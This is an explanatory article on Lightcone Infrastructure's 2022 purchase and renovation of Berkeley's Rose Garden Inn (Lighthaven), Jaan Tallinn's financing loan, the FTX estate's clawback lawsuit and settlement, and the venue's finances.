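# Lightcone Infrastructure's purchase and financing of the Rose Garden Inn in Berkeley

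## The hotel, the buyer and the 2022 purchase

Lightcone Infrastructure is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, led by Oliver Habryka. It runs LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. In November 2022, Lightcone bought the Rose Garden Inn, a small hotel on Telegraph Avenue within walking distance of the University of California campus. It borrowed the $16.5 million purchase price from one of the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn's companies. It then spent about $6 million more on repairs and reopened the hotel as Lighthaven, a venue for conferences and research programs.

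### The buyer

Lightcone began as the team behind the website LessWrong, which grew out of the blogging of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality. The site declined after Yudkowsky left around 2015. Habryka told the podcaster Patrick McKenzie, in *Bits and bricks*, that he got permission to try to revive the site and relaunched it around 2017. The team took the name Lightcone once its work went beyond running a forum.

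Lightcone expanded into buildings in mid-2021. Habryka explains why in his 2024 fundraising appeal, *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*. In interviews, LessWrong's users kept naming two obstacles, finding collaborators and getting good feedback, that new website features would do little to fix. The pandemic lockdowns were also ending. So Lightcone rented office space in downtown Berkeley and ran it for a year or two for people working on the subjects it cared about. A forum thread, *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?*, attributes about $3 million of operating costs in 2022 to the offices. At the time, Lightcone listed seven staff on its website, also paid many contractors, and had never owned real estate.

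Lightcone also had no charitable status of its own. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a charity that ran workshops on clearer thinking, acted as its fiscal sponsor, lending Lightcone its legal and tax standing. Lightcone paid CFAR for this and for help with the accounts. Anyone looking for the hotel in public filings therefore has to look under CFAR. CFAR's 2022 *Form 990*, the annual return that American charities file, lists the hotel's address, 2740 Telegraph Avenue, as CFAR's own. By the 2024 appeal, Lightcone described itself as a registered charity.

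CFAR had also held some of its workshops at the Rose Garden Inn, and Habryka came across the building through them in about 2014, eight years before he bought it.

### The hotel as sold

The owner had put the hotel on the market by 2021. *Rose Garden Inn*, a sales brochure from that year by the brokerage JLL, offers 40 guest rooms on three parcels totaling a little over three quarters of an acre, free of any hotel brand or management contract. The sale included the city's approval to add 17 rooms and three parking spaces, and to serve alcohol with meals in the existing restaurant. JLL emphasized how hard such approvals were to get and told investors that no new hotel had opened in Berkeley since 2000. A price of $16.5 million works out to about $412,000 per existing room, though part of that money paid for the right to build.

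The rooms are in several buildings. 1st Berkeley Hotels' *Rose Garden Inn Hotel*, a booking page from 2006, lists five, two of them landmark mansions from the turn of the twentieth century, and advertises antiques, fireplaces and private balconies. Habryka told McKenzie that he guessed about half the rooms came from piecemeal additions, in which someone enclosed a porch to make a room, built a new porch in front of it, and perhaps put a balcony on top. He said hardly any two walls match. He also put the number of bedrooms at around 50, each with its own bathroom, while JLL advertised 40. He was speaking loosely and some years after the sale, so JLL's brochure is the more reliable source on what Lightcone bought.

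Lightcone has put the property's size at about 20,000 square feet indoors and another 10,000 outdoors, which together make up the 30,000-square-foot campus described in its later fundraising.

All of Lightcone's accounts describe the hotel as being in poor repair. Before the sale closed, it was discussed on a forum of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do the most good with their money and careers, and many of whom read LessWrong. One writer there had stayed at the inn and was shocked by a nightly rate of $500 posted inside the room. Habryka replied that the place was very run down and had been one of the cheapest hotels in Berkeley during the pandemic, with rooms going for as little as $70 a night. He was answering a charge of extravagance, so he had a reason to cite the lowest price he knew, and pandemic rates are a poor guide to those of an ordinary year. Still, the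 writer accepted that probably nobody paid $500, and another visitor who thought they had seen the same sign assumed it was decades old.

### The 2022 deal

Much of the public record of the purchase exists because of a lawsuit. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose charitable arm had funded Lightcone, went bankrupt in November 2022, and the managers of the bankrupt firm later sued to recover money it had paid out. PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024), an online copy of the court docket, shows that the complaint was filed in the Delaware bankruptcy court on May 13, 2024. It lists CFAR, Lightcone Infrastructure, Inc. and Lightcone Rose Garden LLC as separate defendants, along with the FTX Foundation.

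The buyer was Lightcone Rose Garden LLC ("Lightcone RG" in the complaint). Buyers of commercial property often set up a company for a single building to keep any debts or claims from that building separate from their other affairs.

According to FTX's managers, the FTX Foundation and CFAR discussed the purchase throughout 2022, with the idea of making the inn a retreat center for effective altruists. Lightcone has described a somewhat broader plan for a retreat venue, offices and a community space. On July 13, a title company, which holds a buyer's deposit until a sale goes through, received $500,000 toward the purchase from an FTX company. It received another $500,000 from an FTX company on August 18. Whether Lightcone owed the money back became part of the later dispute.

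Lightcone RG closed on the hotel on or about November 4, 2022, according to the complaint. Habryka gives the same date and adds that FTX filed for bankruptcy a week later, on November 11. The two sides were opponents in court, so their agreement makes the date more credible than either statement alone would.

Lightcone has repeatedly given the price as $16.5 million, in the forum thread and again in the 2024 appeal. The *Guardian*, reporting on the complaint, said that $16.5 million of Tallinn's $20 million loan was for the purchase and $3.5 million was for renovation and repairs. Civic Intelligence, a website that sets out charities' finances, shows that CFAR held land, buildings and equipment worth $22.8 million at the start of a year after the purchase and $22.0 million at the end of it. These figures include improvements and any other property CFAR owned, so they are consistent with a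 hotel bought for $16.5 million and then renovated, but they can't confirm the exact price.

Lightcone left the $16.5 million purchase money out of its list of 2022 receipts in *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?*, explaining that the sum had gone straight into the property and that it "felt weird to list as income". The list did include the construction loan of a few million dollars, which came from the same transaction.

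### What the renovation cost, and who paid

Habryka gave his fullest cost breakdown some time after the work was done. He put all renovation at about $7 million to $8 million, including $1.2 million for buying a property next door. The table combines his breakdown with the purchase price.

| Amount | Where it came from | Where it went |
|---|---|---|
| $16.5 million | Tallinn's loan | The Rose Garden Inn |
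| About $3.5 million | Tallinn's loan | Renovation and repairs |
| About $3 million | Largely grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Open Philanthropy | Renovation and repairs |
| $1.2 million | Source not itemized; no mortgage at the time | The property next door |

The whole comes to about $24 million. Lightcone owned the neighboring property outright when Habryka wrote, and it hoped to borrow against it.

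The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommends grants to charities, and most of the money for them comes from Tallinn. So Tallinn, who lent the money for the purchase, probably also provided part of the grant money that went into the repairs. SFF's evaluators use the S-Process, software that Lightcone helped build, which combines the judgments of many independent recommenders. Recommenders who are too close to an applicant recuse themselves. Open Philanthropy distributes money from Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Habryka has not said how much of the $3 million came from each funder, and the word "largely" means that other donors may have contributed.

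Lightcone's published totals for the renovation differ. The 2024 appeal gives approximately $6 million, a statement of expenses from 2023 gives $6.25 million, and Habryka's later figure is $7 million to $8 million.

Most of the difference between the totals comes from the property next door. Habryka's figure, the largest, includes the $1.2 million spent to buy it, which is not a renovation cost. Without that purchase, Habryka's range is $5.8 million to $6.8 million, which contains both of the other totals.

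The remaining difference is mostly due to what each total includes. The $6.25 million covers nine months' pay for two of Lightcone's core staff and two contractors as well as the building work. It made up well over half of the $10.5 million that Lightcone spent that year. Lightcone budgeted another $700,000 for the remaining renovation in the following year. If it spent all of that, the total would reach $6.95 million, slightly above the adjusted range, though excluding the salaries would probably bring it back within the range. The figures agree about as well as can be expected of round numbers from forum posts written at different times for different purposes.

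Lightcone treated only about $3.2 million of the $6.25 million as having increased the property's value. This was the share of the spending it expected to keep as an asset, regardless of who had paid for it, and is separate from the construction loan, which was a similar amount.

The construction loan is listed as $3.3 million in the forum thread, but as $3.5 million in Habryka's later breakdown and the *Guardian*'s account of the complaint. The higher figure fits better with a $20 million loan and a $16.5 million purchase, which would leave $3.5 million. The lower figure comes from a list of income for 2022 alone. It may be what remained after closing costs, or what Lightcone had drawn by the end of the year, but these are guesses.

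The renovation cost came in at around the 85th percentile of the range Habryka had estimated before work began, meaning he had thought there was only about a 15 percent chance of its going higher. He blamed water and mold damage far more extensive than he had expected. He joked to McKenzie that the bathrooms were full of mold, and that he had learned to find it by lying on the floor in different spots and waiting for a headache.

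Berkeley publishes a short list of work that an owner may do without a permit, including repairs. Habryka said that repairs covered practically everything Lightcone did, partly because the building needed so much repair and partly because he had planned the whole project to stay within the rules. To do so, he gave up large design changes that he would have liked to make. The existing hotel zoning already allowed most of what he wanted to do there.

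The overrun came at a bad time for Lightcone, because the loan covered only about half of the work and the rest had to come from grants and its own cash. FTX, one of its main funders in 2022, collapsed within a week of the closing. By early 2023, after paying the last of the renovation bills then due, Lightcone had run out of money, according to Habryka, and it stayed in the red until around the third quarter of that year.

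## Jaan Tallinn's loan and what it means for ownership

Jaan Tallinn is an Estonian programmer and investor. *Jaan Tallinn*, a profile on the financial data site Zonebourse, lists him as a founding partner of Ambient Sound Investments, which four of Skype's founding engineers set up in 2003 to manage their money. He also sits on the board of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. He donated to Lightcone through SFF before he lent it money.

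### How the lender's name came out

Tallinn made the loan through Slimrock Investments Pte. Ltd., a company in Singapore. In 2023, a LessWrong user asked about the company in a post titled *Who is Slimrock Investments Pte. Ltd*. The user had found Slimrock in Alameda County's property records, next to a document called an assignment of rents, and concluded that it was the lender. There was little about Slimrock online, but it appeared on the list of creditors in FTX's bankruptcy. The user asked what connected Slimrock to Lightcone, and why Lightcone had not used a more ordinary lender.

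Habryka replied that Slimrock was Tallinn's company and that he knew nothing more about it. He guessed that it was on the list because FTX owed Tallinn money. Tallinn held a lot of cryptocurrency and, Habryka thought, had been an early investor in Alameda, the trading firm tied to FTX.

Slimrock's listing as a creditor in FTX's bankruptcy is not evidence that FTX supplied the $20 million. A bankrupt firm owes its creditors money, so the listing suggests that Slimrock lost money when FTX failed. But bankrupt companies also list people who only might have a claim, and the listing alone doesn't show how much FTX owed Slimrock, or for what. The questioner accepted Habryka's answer and pointed out, in a follow-up to *Who is Slimrock Investments Pte. Ltd*, that Slimrock was creditor number 2,229, with many more after it.

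In their 2024 complaint, FTX's managers, known as the FTX estate, named Slimrock as the lender and identified a deed of trust and an assignment of rents as the two documents that protect the lender. The *Guardian* tried to reach Tallinn through the Future of Life Institute for its report on the complaint, but neither he nor the institute responded.

### The terms

Lightcone pays 5 percent annual interest on the $20 million loan, or $1 million a year. The loan is interest-only, so these payments don't reduce the debt. *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* puts the due date in early November, around the anniversary of the purchase.

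The date by which Lightcone must repay the $20 million principal is not public. In a forum thread about its 2022 income, Lightcone said only that it would owe Tallinn about $16 million or a hotel "at some point in the future". When the loan matures, Lightcone will have to find the whole sum at once by selling the property, borrowing elsewhere or raising donations, unless Tallinn agrees to an extension.

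### What Slimrock could do after a default

Lightcone calls the loan a mortgage, and for most purposes it works like one. Under a California deed of trust, the borrower keeps the building and uses it as any owner would, while a third party, the trustee, holds the power to sell it. If the borrower defaults, the lender can ask the trustee to begin a sale without going to court. The borrower then has about three months to catch up before the trustee can advertise an auction. Anyone may bid, and the lender can bid with the debt instead of cash. The proceeds go first to the lender, up to the amount it is owed, then to later creditors, and then to the borrower. If the sale brings in less than the debt, California law generally stops the lender from suing the borrower for the difference.

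This last rule explains Lightcone's phrase about owing either the money or a hotel. If Lightcone failed to repay, Slimrock would have to win the auction to own Lighthaven, or persuade Lightcone to hand over the property to avoid one. CinnasVerses, a pseudonymous critic, left out this step in April 2026 when writing that Slimrock would own Lighthaven if Lightcone failed to repay. CinnasVerses posts on SneerClub, a forum that mocks the LessWrong community. Slimrock might well end up with the building anyway, because outsiders have little reason to outbid a lender whose loan is as large as the property's value.

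The assignment of rents would let Slimrock collect the property's income after a default without waiting for a sale. That income has become substantial. ProPublica's *Center For Applied Rationality*, a database of the charity's tax returns, shows CFAR's rental income rising from $19,000 in 2022 to $457,253 in 2023. For 2024, Civic Intelligence's *Center for Applied Rationality* lists $2,224,970, more than twice the yearly interest. CinnasVerses suggests that CFAR may have counted Lighthaven's event fees as rent, which would explain the growth.

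### Who owns the venue

In Lightcone's 2024 appeal, Habryka listed "ownership of a world-class 20,000 sq. ft. campus" among the organization's advantages. Lightcone's 2025 appeal reports the venue's income and costs under the name Lighthaven LLC. According to a June 2026 LessWrong post, Lightcone owns Lighthaven LLC, which owns the property.

The hotel's buyer in 2022, however, was Lightcone Rose Garden LLC. Tagvenue's event-space listing, *Lighthaven*, still gives that as the name of Habryka's company. The buyer may have changed its name to Lighthaven LLC or transferred the property to another company. The current deed, on file with Alameda County, would show the legal owner.

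CFAR's tax returns seem to differ from this account, and critics have accused Lightcone and CFAR of telling their supporters one thing and the tax authorities another. CFAR's total liabilities rose from $1.15 million at the end of 2021 to $21.4 million a year later, according to ProPublica, and reached $23.6 million at the end of 2023. CFAR stated outright on its 2024 return that it had acquired the Rose Garden Inn in 2022 to expand its research center.

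The two accounts are compatible for the first two of these years, because Lightcone was then a project of CFAR, and a fiscal sponsor commonly holds a project's property and employs its staff. CFAR treated Lightcone this way even on the 2024 return, where it described most of its research as taking place under the "Lightcone" project brand and listed Habryka and many of his colleagues as its own employees. The program that included Lightcone, LessWrong and the campus accounted for $8.7 million of CFAR's $10.2 million in spending.

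The accounts for the end of 2024 are harder to reconcile. By then Lightcone described itself as a registered charity, yet CFAR still reported the property and the mortgage on December 31. Critics who read Lightcone's separate return for that year say it listed cash and money owed to it, but no buildings. Habryka was probably writing as head of the group that ran the campus and expected to keep it, before any formal transfer of ownership. If CFAR has since transferred the property, the two charities' returns for 2025 should show it.

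CFAR's answers to two routine questions on the 2024 return don't fit this explanation. The tax authorities normally treat a company with a single owner as part of that owner, and ask charities whether they wholly own any such company. CFAR answered no, as Civic Intelligence shows, and it also denied having any related organizations. The first answer should have been yes if CFAR owned Lightcone Rose Garden LLC, and if it didn't, it is unclear why CFAR reported the hotel and its debt as its own. A mistake on the form seems more likely, since CFAR reported the building, the mortgage and the interest in detail, but the returns aren't enough to establish who owned the company.

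### The remark about equity

The best evidence that Tallinn is the real owner is a remark attributed to Habryka. According to CinnasVerses, when people asked whether the property was in danger, Habryka wrote that a company of Tallinn's owned "100% of the equity in Lighthaven", so the venue was "not really at risk", though the details were a bit messy.

Equity normally means the value an owner would have left after paying off the debts on a property. It is separate from legal title, which belongs to whoever the deed names, and from a lender's security, which is a right to take payment from the property ahead of other creditors. The public documents give Slimrock security but not ownership, and a lender with only a deed of trust has no claim on any value above the debt.

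Habryka's estimates suggest a looser meaning. In 2023 he valued the property at about $19 million, slightly less than the loan. In late 2024 he used a figure of $20 million, exactly the size of the loan, and added that a buyer who wanted an ordinary hotel might pay only about $15 million. On any of these figures, the debt equals or exceeds the property's value, which leaves the owner no equity. That would also explain why he thought the venue was safe, if the people asking were worried about the FTX lawsuit. A creditor who won a judgment against Lightcone would gain little by seizing a building whose full value was already pledged to Slimrock.

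In 2023 he also counted about $350,000 of the property's yearly cost as long-term savings for Lightcone. This makes sense only if Lightcone, not Tallinn, benefits when the property gains value. So the remark was probably a careless way of saying that the lender's claim covered everything. But the loan agreement isn't public, and it could give Slimrock a stake in the company or a share of any gain, which would be consistent with the phrase "a bit messy."

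### Whether the payments are interest

Some critics argue that the yearly $1 million is not interest but repayment of an interest-free loan, which would clear the debt in 20 years. If so, each payment would reduce the balance, yet Habryka still gave it as $20 million in late 2024, two years after the purchase. That evidence is not conclusive, because he gave a round figure and Lightcone had put off a payment.

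CFAR's 2024 return is better evidence of whether the loan carries interest. It records $1,082,308 in interest expense, and an interest-free loan would have no interest to record. Five percent interest on $20 million would be $1 million, and the remaining $82,000 or so could be interest on CFAR's other debts. Critics could point out that the charity's mortgage debt fell during the year from $21.87 million to $20.85 million, a drop close to one yearly payment. But repaying principal is not an expense, so it would not explain the interest CFAR recorded.

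CFAR already had close to $1 million in liabilities in 2018, four years before the hotel purchase. These may have come from another mortgaged property, in Bodega Bay, which CinnasVerses mentions. If Slimrock's loan still stood at $20 million at the end of 2024, CFAR's remaining mortgage debt was about $850,000, a plausible figure for an older loan. If Lightcone had repaid even $1 million of the principal, the other mortgages would have to total $1.85 million, well above everything CFAR owed before the purchase. Lightcone had no mortgage on the property next door that could account for the difference.

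The balance may have dropped during 2024 because the opening figure included a year of unpaid interest, which CFAR then paid. Habryka has dated the deferred payment to 2023 in one place and to 2024 in another, so the timing is uncertain. Even so, the recorded interest and the size of the remaining debt suggest an ordinary interest-only loan.

### A donor who is also the lender

Tallinn could probably have earned more elsewhere. Habryka guessed in 2023 that Tallinn's investments had returned 10 to 20 percent a year over the previous 10 to 15 years. At those rates, $20 million would earn $2 million to $4 million a year, compared with the $1 million Lightcone pays. But those returns came from risky assets, especially cryptocurrency, and Habryka thought that for Tallinn, holding something steadier was probably worth the lower return, though he said he was not at all confident of this.

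A commercial mortgage is a fairer comparison. In late 2025 Habryka estimated that borrowing against the building next door, worth about $1 million, would cost around $70,000 a year in interest. A bank would be unlikely to lend more than the building is worth, so that implies a rate of at least 7 percent. At 7 percent, the interest on Slimrock's loan would be $1.4 million a year, so Tallinn's rate saves Lightcone about $400,000 a year. The comparison is rough, because the loans differ in size and date. But few banks would have lent $20 million against a run-down hotel that had just sold for $16.5 million. Tallinn has also let Lightcone pay a year's interest late, and he advanced money toward its settlement with the FTX estate.

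Some of the money that donors give to Lightcone goes to Tallinn's company, just as donors to any charity with a mortgage help pay its lender. Lightcone used donations to make the deferred payment in 2025. Tallinn is also a donor, so part of what he gives may come back to him as interest. In late 2025, SFF offered up to $325,000 in matching funds for other people's donations. If Tallinn supplied all of it, his gift would cover about four months of interest on his loan. Counting his other gifts would change this comparison.

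CinnasVerses suggests that Tallinn collects tax deductions for giving to a charity whose largest expense is repaying him. The post contains no evidence about his taxes. Interest was also not the largest expense in 2024, when CFAR spent $2.4 million on salaries and benefits and $1.92 million on a legal settlement. The description may fit 2025 better, since Lightcone paid two years' interest that year, a total of $2 million.

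CinnasVerses also overstates what Tallinn would gain from a default by saying Slimrock would keep $20 million of freshly renovated real estate. If the property sold for the $15 million that Habryka thought a hotel buyer might pay, Slimrock would lose $5 million of its principal. Lightcone would lose the campus and the grant money and its own funds that it had put into the renovation.

Tallinn's roles as lender and donor leave Lightcone unusually dependent on him. By late 2024, two of its three largest funders, FTX and Open Philanthropy, had stopped giving, and the third was SFF. If Tallinn cut his donations, Lightcone would find it harder to pay the interest, and he would also decide what happened after a missed payment. So far he has given Lightcone more time.

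## FTX's money and the settlement with its creditors

Sam Bankman-Fried ran FTX and controlled Alameda, an affiliated trading firm. On November 2, 2022, the news site CoinDesk raised concerns about how closely the two businesses were entangled, and on November 11 both filed for bankruptcy. The SEC, the US securities regulator, alleged that the filing ended a multi-year fraud that had left a multi-billion-dollar shortfall.

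Lightcone closed on the Rose Garden Inn on about November 4, two days after CoinDesk's report. The FTX estate described FTX's contribution as a short-term loan, which Lightcone was to repay once the financing for the hotel closed. So Lightcone already expected the main financing to come from someone else, and two days would be very little time to arrange a $20 million mortgage. It therefore seems unlikely that Tallinn stepped in at the last moment to replace FTX as the project's backer, a possibility one of Lightcone's critics has raised.

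### The estate's claim

The estate's 2024 lawsuit against CFAR and Lightcone was a separate case within FTX's main bankruptcy (number 22-11068). PacerMonitor lists it as a claim for "fraudulent transfer" under section 548 of the bankruptcy code. Despite the name, the recipient of such a transfer may have done nothing wrong. The law lets an estate recover money that a company gave away in the two years before its bankruptcy if the company meant to cheat its creditors, or if it was insolvent and got too little in return. Charities are especially vulnerable to these claims because a donor gets almost nothing back that creditors could use.

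The estate wanted $4.9 million, according to Protos' *FTX chasing $5M spent on ‘right-wing’ conference venue* (2024). That sum included a $2 million grant in March 2022 and 14 wire transfers, totaling $2.9 million, that ended in October. Protos describes a $1 million deposit on the hotel as an additional payment, but the wires total $2.9 million only if they include the deposit. Ten of them made up a $1.5 million grant on October 3, and two each paid half of the deposit. The other two, on July 8 and September 20, must then account for the remaining $400,000.

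| Date in 2022 | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| March 3 | $2 million | Grant to CFAR |
| July 8 and September 20 | About $400,000 in total | Grants, by Habryka's account |
| July 13 and August 18 | $1 million in total | Deposit on the Rose Garden Inn |
| October 3 | $1.5 million | Grant for general support of Lightcone |
| Total | $4.9 million | |

Without the deposit, the grants come to $3.9 million, which matches Habryka's figure of around $4 million. The two sides therefore agreed on roughly how much FTX had paid, but disagreed about what the money had bought and how much of it Lightcone should return.

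### What FTX's money paid for

The FTX estate alleged that Lightcone had bought the hotel partly with FTX's money, and it tied two payments to the property, the deposit and the October grant. It said its records did not show that anyone had repaid the deposit. It alleged "upon information and belief" that a material portion of the October grant had gone toward buying and renovating the hotel. Lawyers use that phrase for something they believe but have not yet been able to check against the other side's records. Protos described a broader claim, writing that FTX was demanding back $5 million that it said had bankrolled the purchase.

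The deposit helped Lightcone secure the purchase but probably didn't go toward the price. The money went from an account of North Dimension, an Alameda subsidiary, to the title company handling the sale. Habryka says that Lightcone never owned it and that the title company was due to return it just as FTX collapsed. His contacts at FTX were gone, and the title company could not reach North Dimension at its usual address. After a few weeks, the title company asked Lightcone for help, and Lightcone passed on the contact details it had.

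In June 2024, 19 months after the sale, Habryka thought the title company still had the $1 million. A forum user found this odd, since such accounts usually close within a couple of months. Habryka was also confused. Protos reports that he told the news site SFGate he was only guessing where the money was. Tallinn's loan supports the more important part of his account, because it covered the full price of the hotel and Lightcone had no need to use FTX's deposit.

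How Lightcone spent the grants is less clear. Habryka says it had spent almost all of the money by the time FTX collapsed, mostly on its downtown offices, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, a related site for technical research. But the October grant was for general support, so Lightcone was free to spend it on the hotel, and it arrived only 39 days before the bankruptcy. Lightcone was spending about $8 million a year at the time, or roughly $850,000 in 39 days. At that rate, at least $650,000 of the grant would have been left when FTX failed, unless Lightcone used it to pay earlier bills.

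Some of the remaining FTX money may have helped pay for the renovation. Habryka wrote in 2023 that the building work had used some of the funding Lightcone received in 2022, and that Lightcone would otherwise still have had a good deal of money in the bank. FTX's grants could have helped even if the grants spent on the building came largely from SFF and Open Philanthropy. If they covered the offices and the website, they left more of Lightcone's other money for the hotel.

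After the *Guardian* reported on the lawsuit, Habryka said that "no FTX funds were used in the purchase of Lighthaven." That is probably true of the purchase price, but it leaves out the deposit, which FTX put up for almost four months, and it doesn't cover the renovation.

### Lightcone's response

In 2023, a year before the lawsuit, Habryka publicly told prospective donors that there were good arguments that Lightcone owed FTX's creditors about $1.5 million, and that the creditors might ask for as much as $4 million. He was unsure what the right thing to do was. He didn't explain the lower figure, but it is the size of the October grant, which was the payment closest to the bankruptcy and the one Lightcone had had the least time to spend. When a reader warned him that saying this in public might encourage someone to sue, he replied that he had thought about it for a few hours and consulted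 CFAR before deciding to be open.

Habryka was less open with the FTX estate. According to the estate's filings, CFAR ignored its messages for months in 2023 and replied only after the estate asked the court in October to make CFAR hand over information. Forum users found this hard to reconcile with Habryka's criticism of the effective altruism movement over its ties to FTX, and asked why he hadn't offered the money back.

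Habryka admitted that Lightcone had left some of the messages unanswered. Everyone he consulted had told him to hire a lawyer first, and he spent several months interviewing bankruptcy specialists. He recalled that they all advised him to wait, because it wasn't clear that the estate was ready to settle, and the estate could use anything he said against him. He later thought the advice was "kind of a mistake" and that blaming one's lawyers is a poor excuse for immoral behavior, though he didn't feel very guilty about following it.

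He said Lightcone no longer had the money from FTX. In 2023 he asked Open Philanthropy and SFF for funds to pay FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy refused, and SFF's grant barely covered Lightcone's existing bills. This reasonably explains why Lightcone didn't pay in early 2023, but it doesn't explain the silence, since Lightcone could have told the estate it was short of cash. Other charities did pay in full. Effective Ventures, an umbrella organization for effective altruist projects, gave the estate as much as it had received from FTX in 2022.

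Before the estate sued, Lightcone offered to settle for about $700,000, apparently out of some $900,000 in assets and cash. Habryka said the offer was more than Lightcone had left uncommitted when FTX collapsed, and that the estate rejected it without making a counteroffer. A forum user calculated that it equaled about 17.5 cents per dollar of grants. The user doubted that the amount should have been based on Lightcone's finances, because the estate also had claims against CFAR and the company that bought the hotel. Habryka wouldn't say whether CFAR or the company had made an offer, citing legal privilege.

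Lightcone's separate corporation, which the estate named as a defendant, had almost no assets. Habryka had set it up for future projects, and by June 2024 its largest transaction was his deposit of $50 into its bank account. The dispute with FTX had delayed his plans for it, which helps explain why CFAR still held the hotel and employed Lightcone's staff long after the purchase.

Habryka also argued that bankruptcy law is unfair to charities that have already spent a donation in good faith. A 1998 federal law protects some donations by individuals from such claims, and he wanted Congress to extend it to donations by companies and foundations. A forum user replied that this wouldn't have helped Lightcone, because the law gives no protection when the donor intended to defraud its creditors. The user also argued that protecting gifts made within months of a collapse would encourage the owners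 of failing companies to give away money owed to creditors, and that the charity had got some work done with the money while FTX's victims had got nothing from it. The reply is convincing about Lightcone's case, because fraud was central to the case against FTX's leaders and Habryka's reform would still have let the estate use that argument, its strongest.

### The settlement

In June 2024, Habryka said Lightcone would fight the lawsuit. On June 21, the two sides agreed to give the defendants more time to respond, and the court had scheduled a first conference for July 17. The case was over by late November, when Lightcone published *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, so the parties settled between late June and late November.

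Lightcone says it settled for $1.7 million, about 35 percent of the estate's $4.9 million claim and almost two and a half times Lightcone's first offer. The appeal doesn't give the other terms, including what happened to the deposit. If the estate also recovered the $1 million deposit from the title company, it got back $2.7 million of the $4.9 million.

CFAR reported a slightly larger legal settlement, $1.92 million, on its 2024 tax return. CFAR was also a defendant, so it may have added about $220,000 of its own, or the figure may include related costs. The larger sum better matches Habryka's remark that Lightcone ended up giving back "around half" of FTX's funding, since it is 49 percent of the $3.9 million in grants, while $1.7 million is 44 percent.

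Lightcone also paid legal fees equal to about 15 percent of what FTX had given it, or nearly $600,000 if Habryka was counting only the grants. The settlement and the fees together used up close to 60 percent of the grants. Habryka says the case also took most of his energy for a year.

### How the settlement reduces SFF's grants

The $1.7 million for the settlement came from Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Corporation, SFF's parent organization. Part of it was an advance on future donations. When SFF or a similar process recommends a grant to Lightcone, Tallinn expects to pay only half and count the other half toward the advance, until he has withheld $1.29 million.

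If SFF recommends $1 million, for example, Lightcone receives $500,000 and the amount still to be withheld falls by $500,000. Withholding $1.29 million at this rate takes $2.58 million in recommendations, and Lightcone receives the other half. The remaining $410,000 of the settlement money was in effect a gift. Habryka says the repayment figure is lower because of complicated settlement negotiations, after which Tallinn decided that $1.29 million was fairer.

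The arrangement is easier on Lightcone than an ordinary loan. As Habryka describes it, Lightcone doesn't have to send Tallinn any cash, and if SFF stopped recommending grants, there would be nothing to withhold. But it came at a bad time, because it halved the funding Lightcone could expect from SFF, its one remaining large funder. Habryka estimated very roughly that Lightcone had kept only a sixth of its 2022 funding sources.

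The withholding also reduced the match on donations from people who had nothing to do with FTX. For its 2026 fundraiser, Lightcone applied to SFF for a 25 percent match on up to $2.6 million of other people's donations. Because Tallinn was holding back half, the actual rate was 12.5 percent, and the most Lightcone could receive from the match fell from $650,000 to $325,000.

The other $325,000 would count toward the advance. Lightcone said that if it met its fundraising target, it would be very close to receiving SFF's recommendations in full again. This implies that Tallinn had already held back nearly $965,000 and SFF had recommended nearly $1.9 million for Lightcone in about a year. By that estimate, SFF's support had stayed strong, although Lightcone received only half of the recommended money.

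### FTX's influence on the decision to buy

FTX may have influenced the purchase more through the expectations it created than through the money it paid. Habryka says he never intended the venue to break even because FTX had encouraged Lightcone to expand aggressively. He expected donations to make up the difference. If the closing had been two weeks later, Lightcone and Tallinn would have had to decide on the loan knowing that FTX could no longer donate.

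In late 2024, Habryka guessed, judging by how the project had turned out, that it would have made sense even without FTX. But he thought that without FTX, nobody would have had nearly enough appetite for risk to fund it in advance.

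## Whether the venue covers its interest and was worth buying

In 2025, Lighthaven earned enough to pay about 60 percent of its interest. According to Lightcone Infrastructure's December 2025 fundraising appeal, the venue took in about $3.2 million and cost about $3.6 million, including $1 million in interest owed to Tallinn's company. Its other costs were $2.6 million, which left about $600,000 for interest. Donors covered the remaining $400,000.

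### How revenue and costs have grown

Habryka originally expected the venue to lose about $1 million a year. In *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, he compared his forecasts with the results up to then. The table adds the 2025 results from the later appeal.

| Year | Revenue | Costs before interest | Left for the $1 million interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, forecast a year earlier | $1.0 million | $0.8 million | $0.2 million |
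| 2024, reported that November | $1.8 million | $1.6 million | $0.2 million |
| 2025, forecast in November 2024 | $2.6 million | $1.6 million | $1.0 million |
| 2025, reported that December | $3.2 million | $2.6 million | $0.6 million |

In both years Lightcone earned far more than Habryka had forecast, but higher costs used up the whole gain. Costs rose by $1 million in 2025, though he had expected them to stay at $1.6 million because he saw inefficiencies to fix and thought some 2024 expenses wouldn't recur.

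Lightcone published both sets of results before the year ended. CFAR's rental income for all of 2024 was about $400,000 more than Habryka's revenue figure. The year may have ended better than he reported, or CFAR's figure may include rent from other property.

Lightcone budgeted $1.6 million for venue upkeep in 2025. The largest items were cleaning and porters ($320,000), property tax ($300,000), and operations and sales ($240,000). It budgeted another $1.4 million for its six core staff, and Habryka guessed that about 65 percent of their time would go to LessWrong. The other 35 percent would cost about $490,000, and at least some of that work was for the venue. If Lightcone's 2025 accounts also left core staff out of the venue's costs, the venue's real shortfall was more than $400,000.

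### The property tax claim

*Lighthaven DC*, a June 2026 LessWrong post about opening a similar venue in Washington, gives a better result for the Berkeley venue in 2025. It puts revenue at $3.25 million and operating profit at roughly $850,000, enough to cover 85 percent of the interest.

Property tax probably explains most of the difference. Lightcone counted about $300,000 of it as a cost in 2025, but it has applied for an exemption and would get back what it paid while awaiting a decision. Adding $300,000 to the $600,000 in Lightcone's own accounts gives $900,000, close to the post's figure. A commenter on SneerClub reached a similar conclusion and objected to treating the exemption as if Lightcone already had it.

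Lightcone applied for a property tax exemption around late 2024. Habryka expected the process to take two to three years, so a decision could come as late as the end of 2027. California exempts property that charities own and use only for charitable purposes, so Lighthaven's hotel stays and rentals to outside customers could count against the application.

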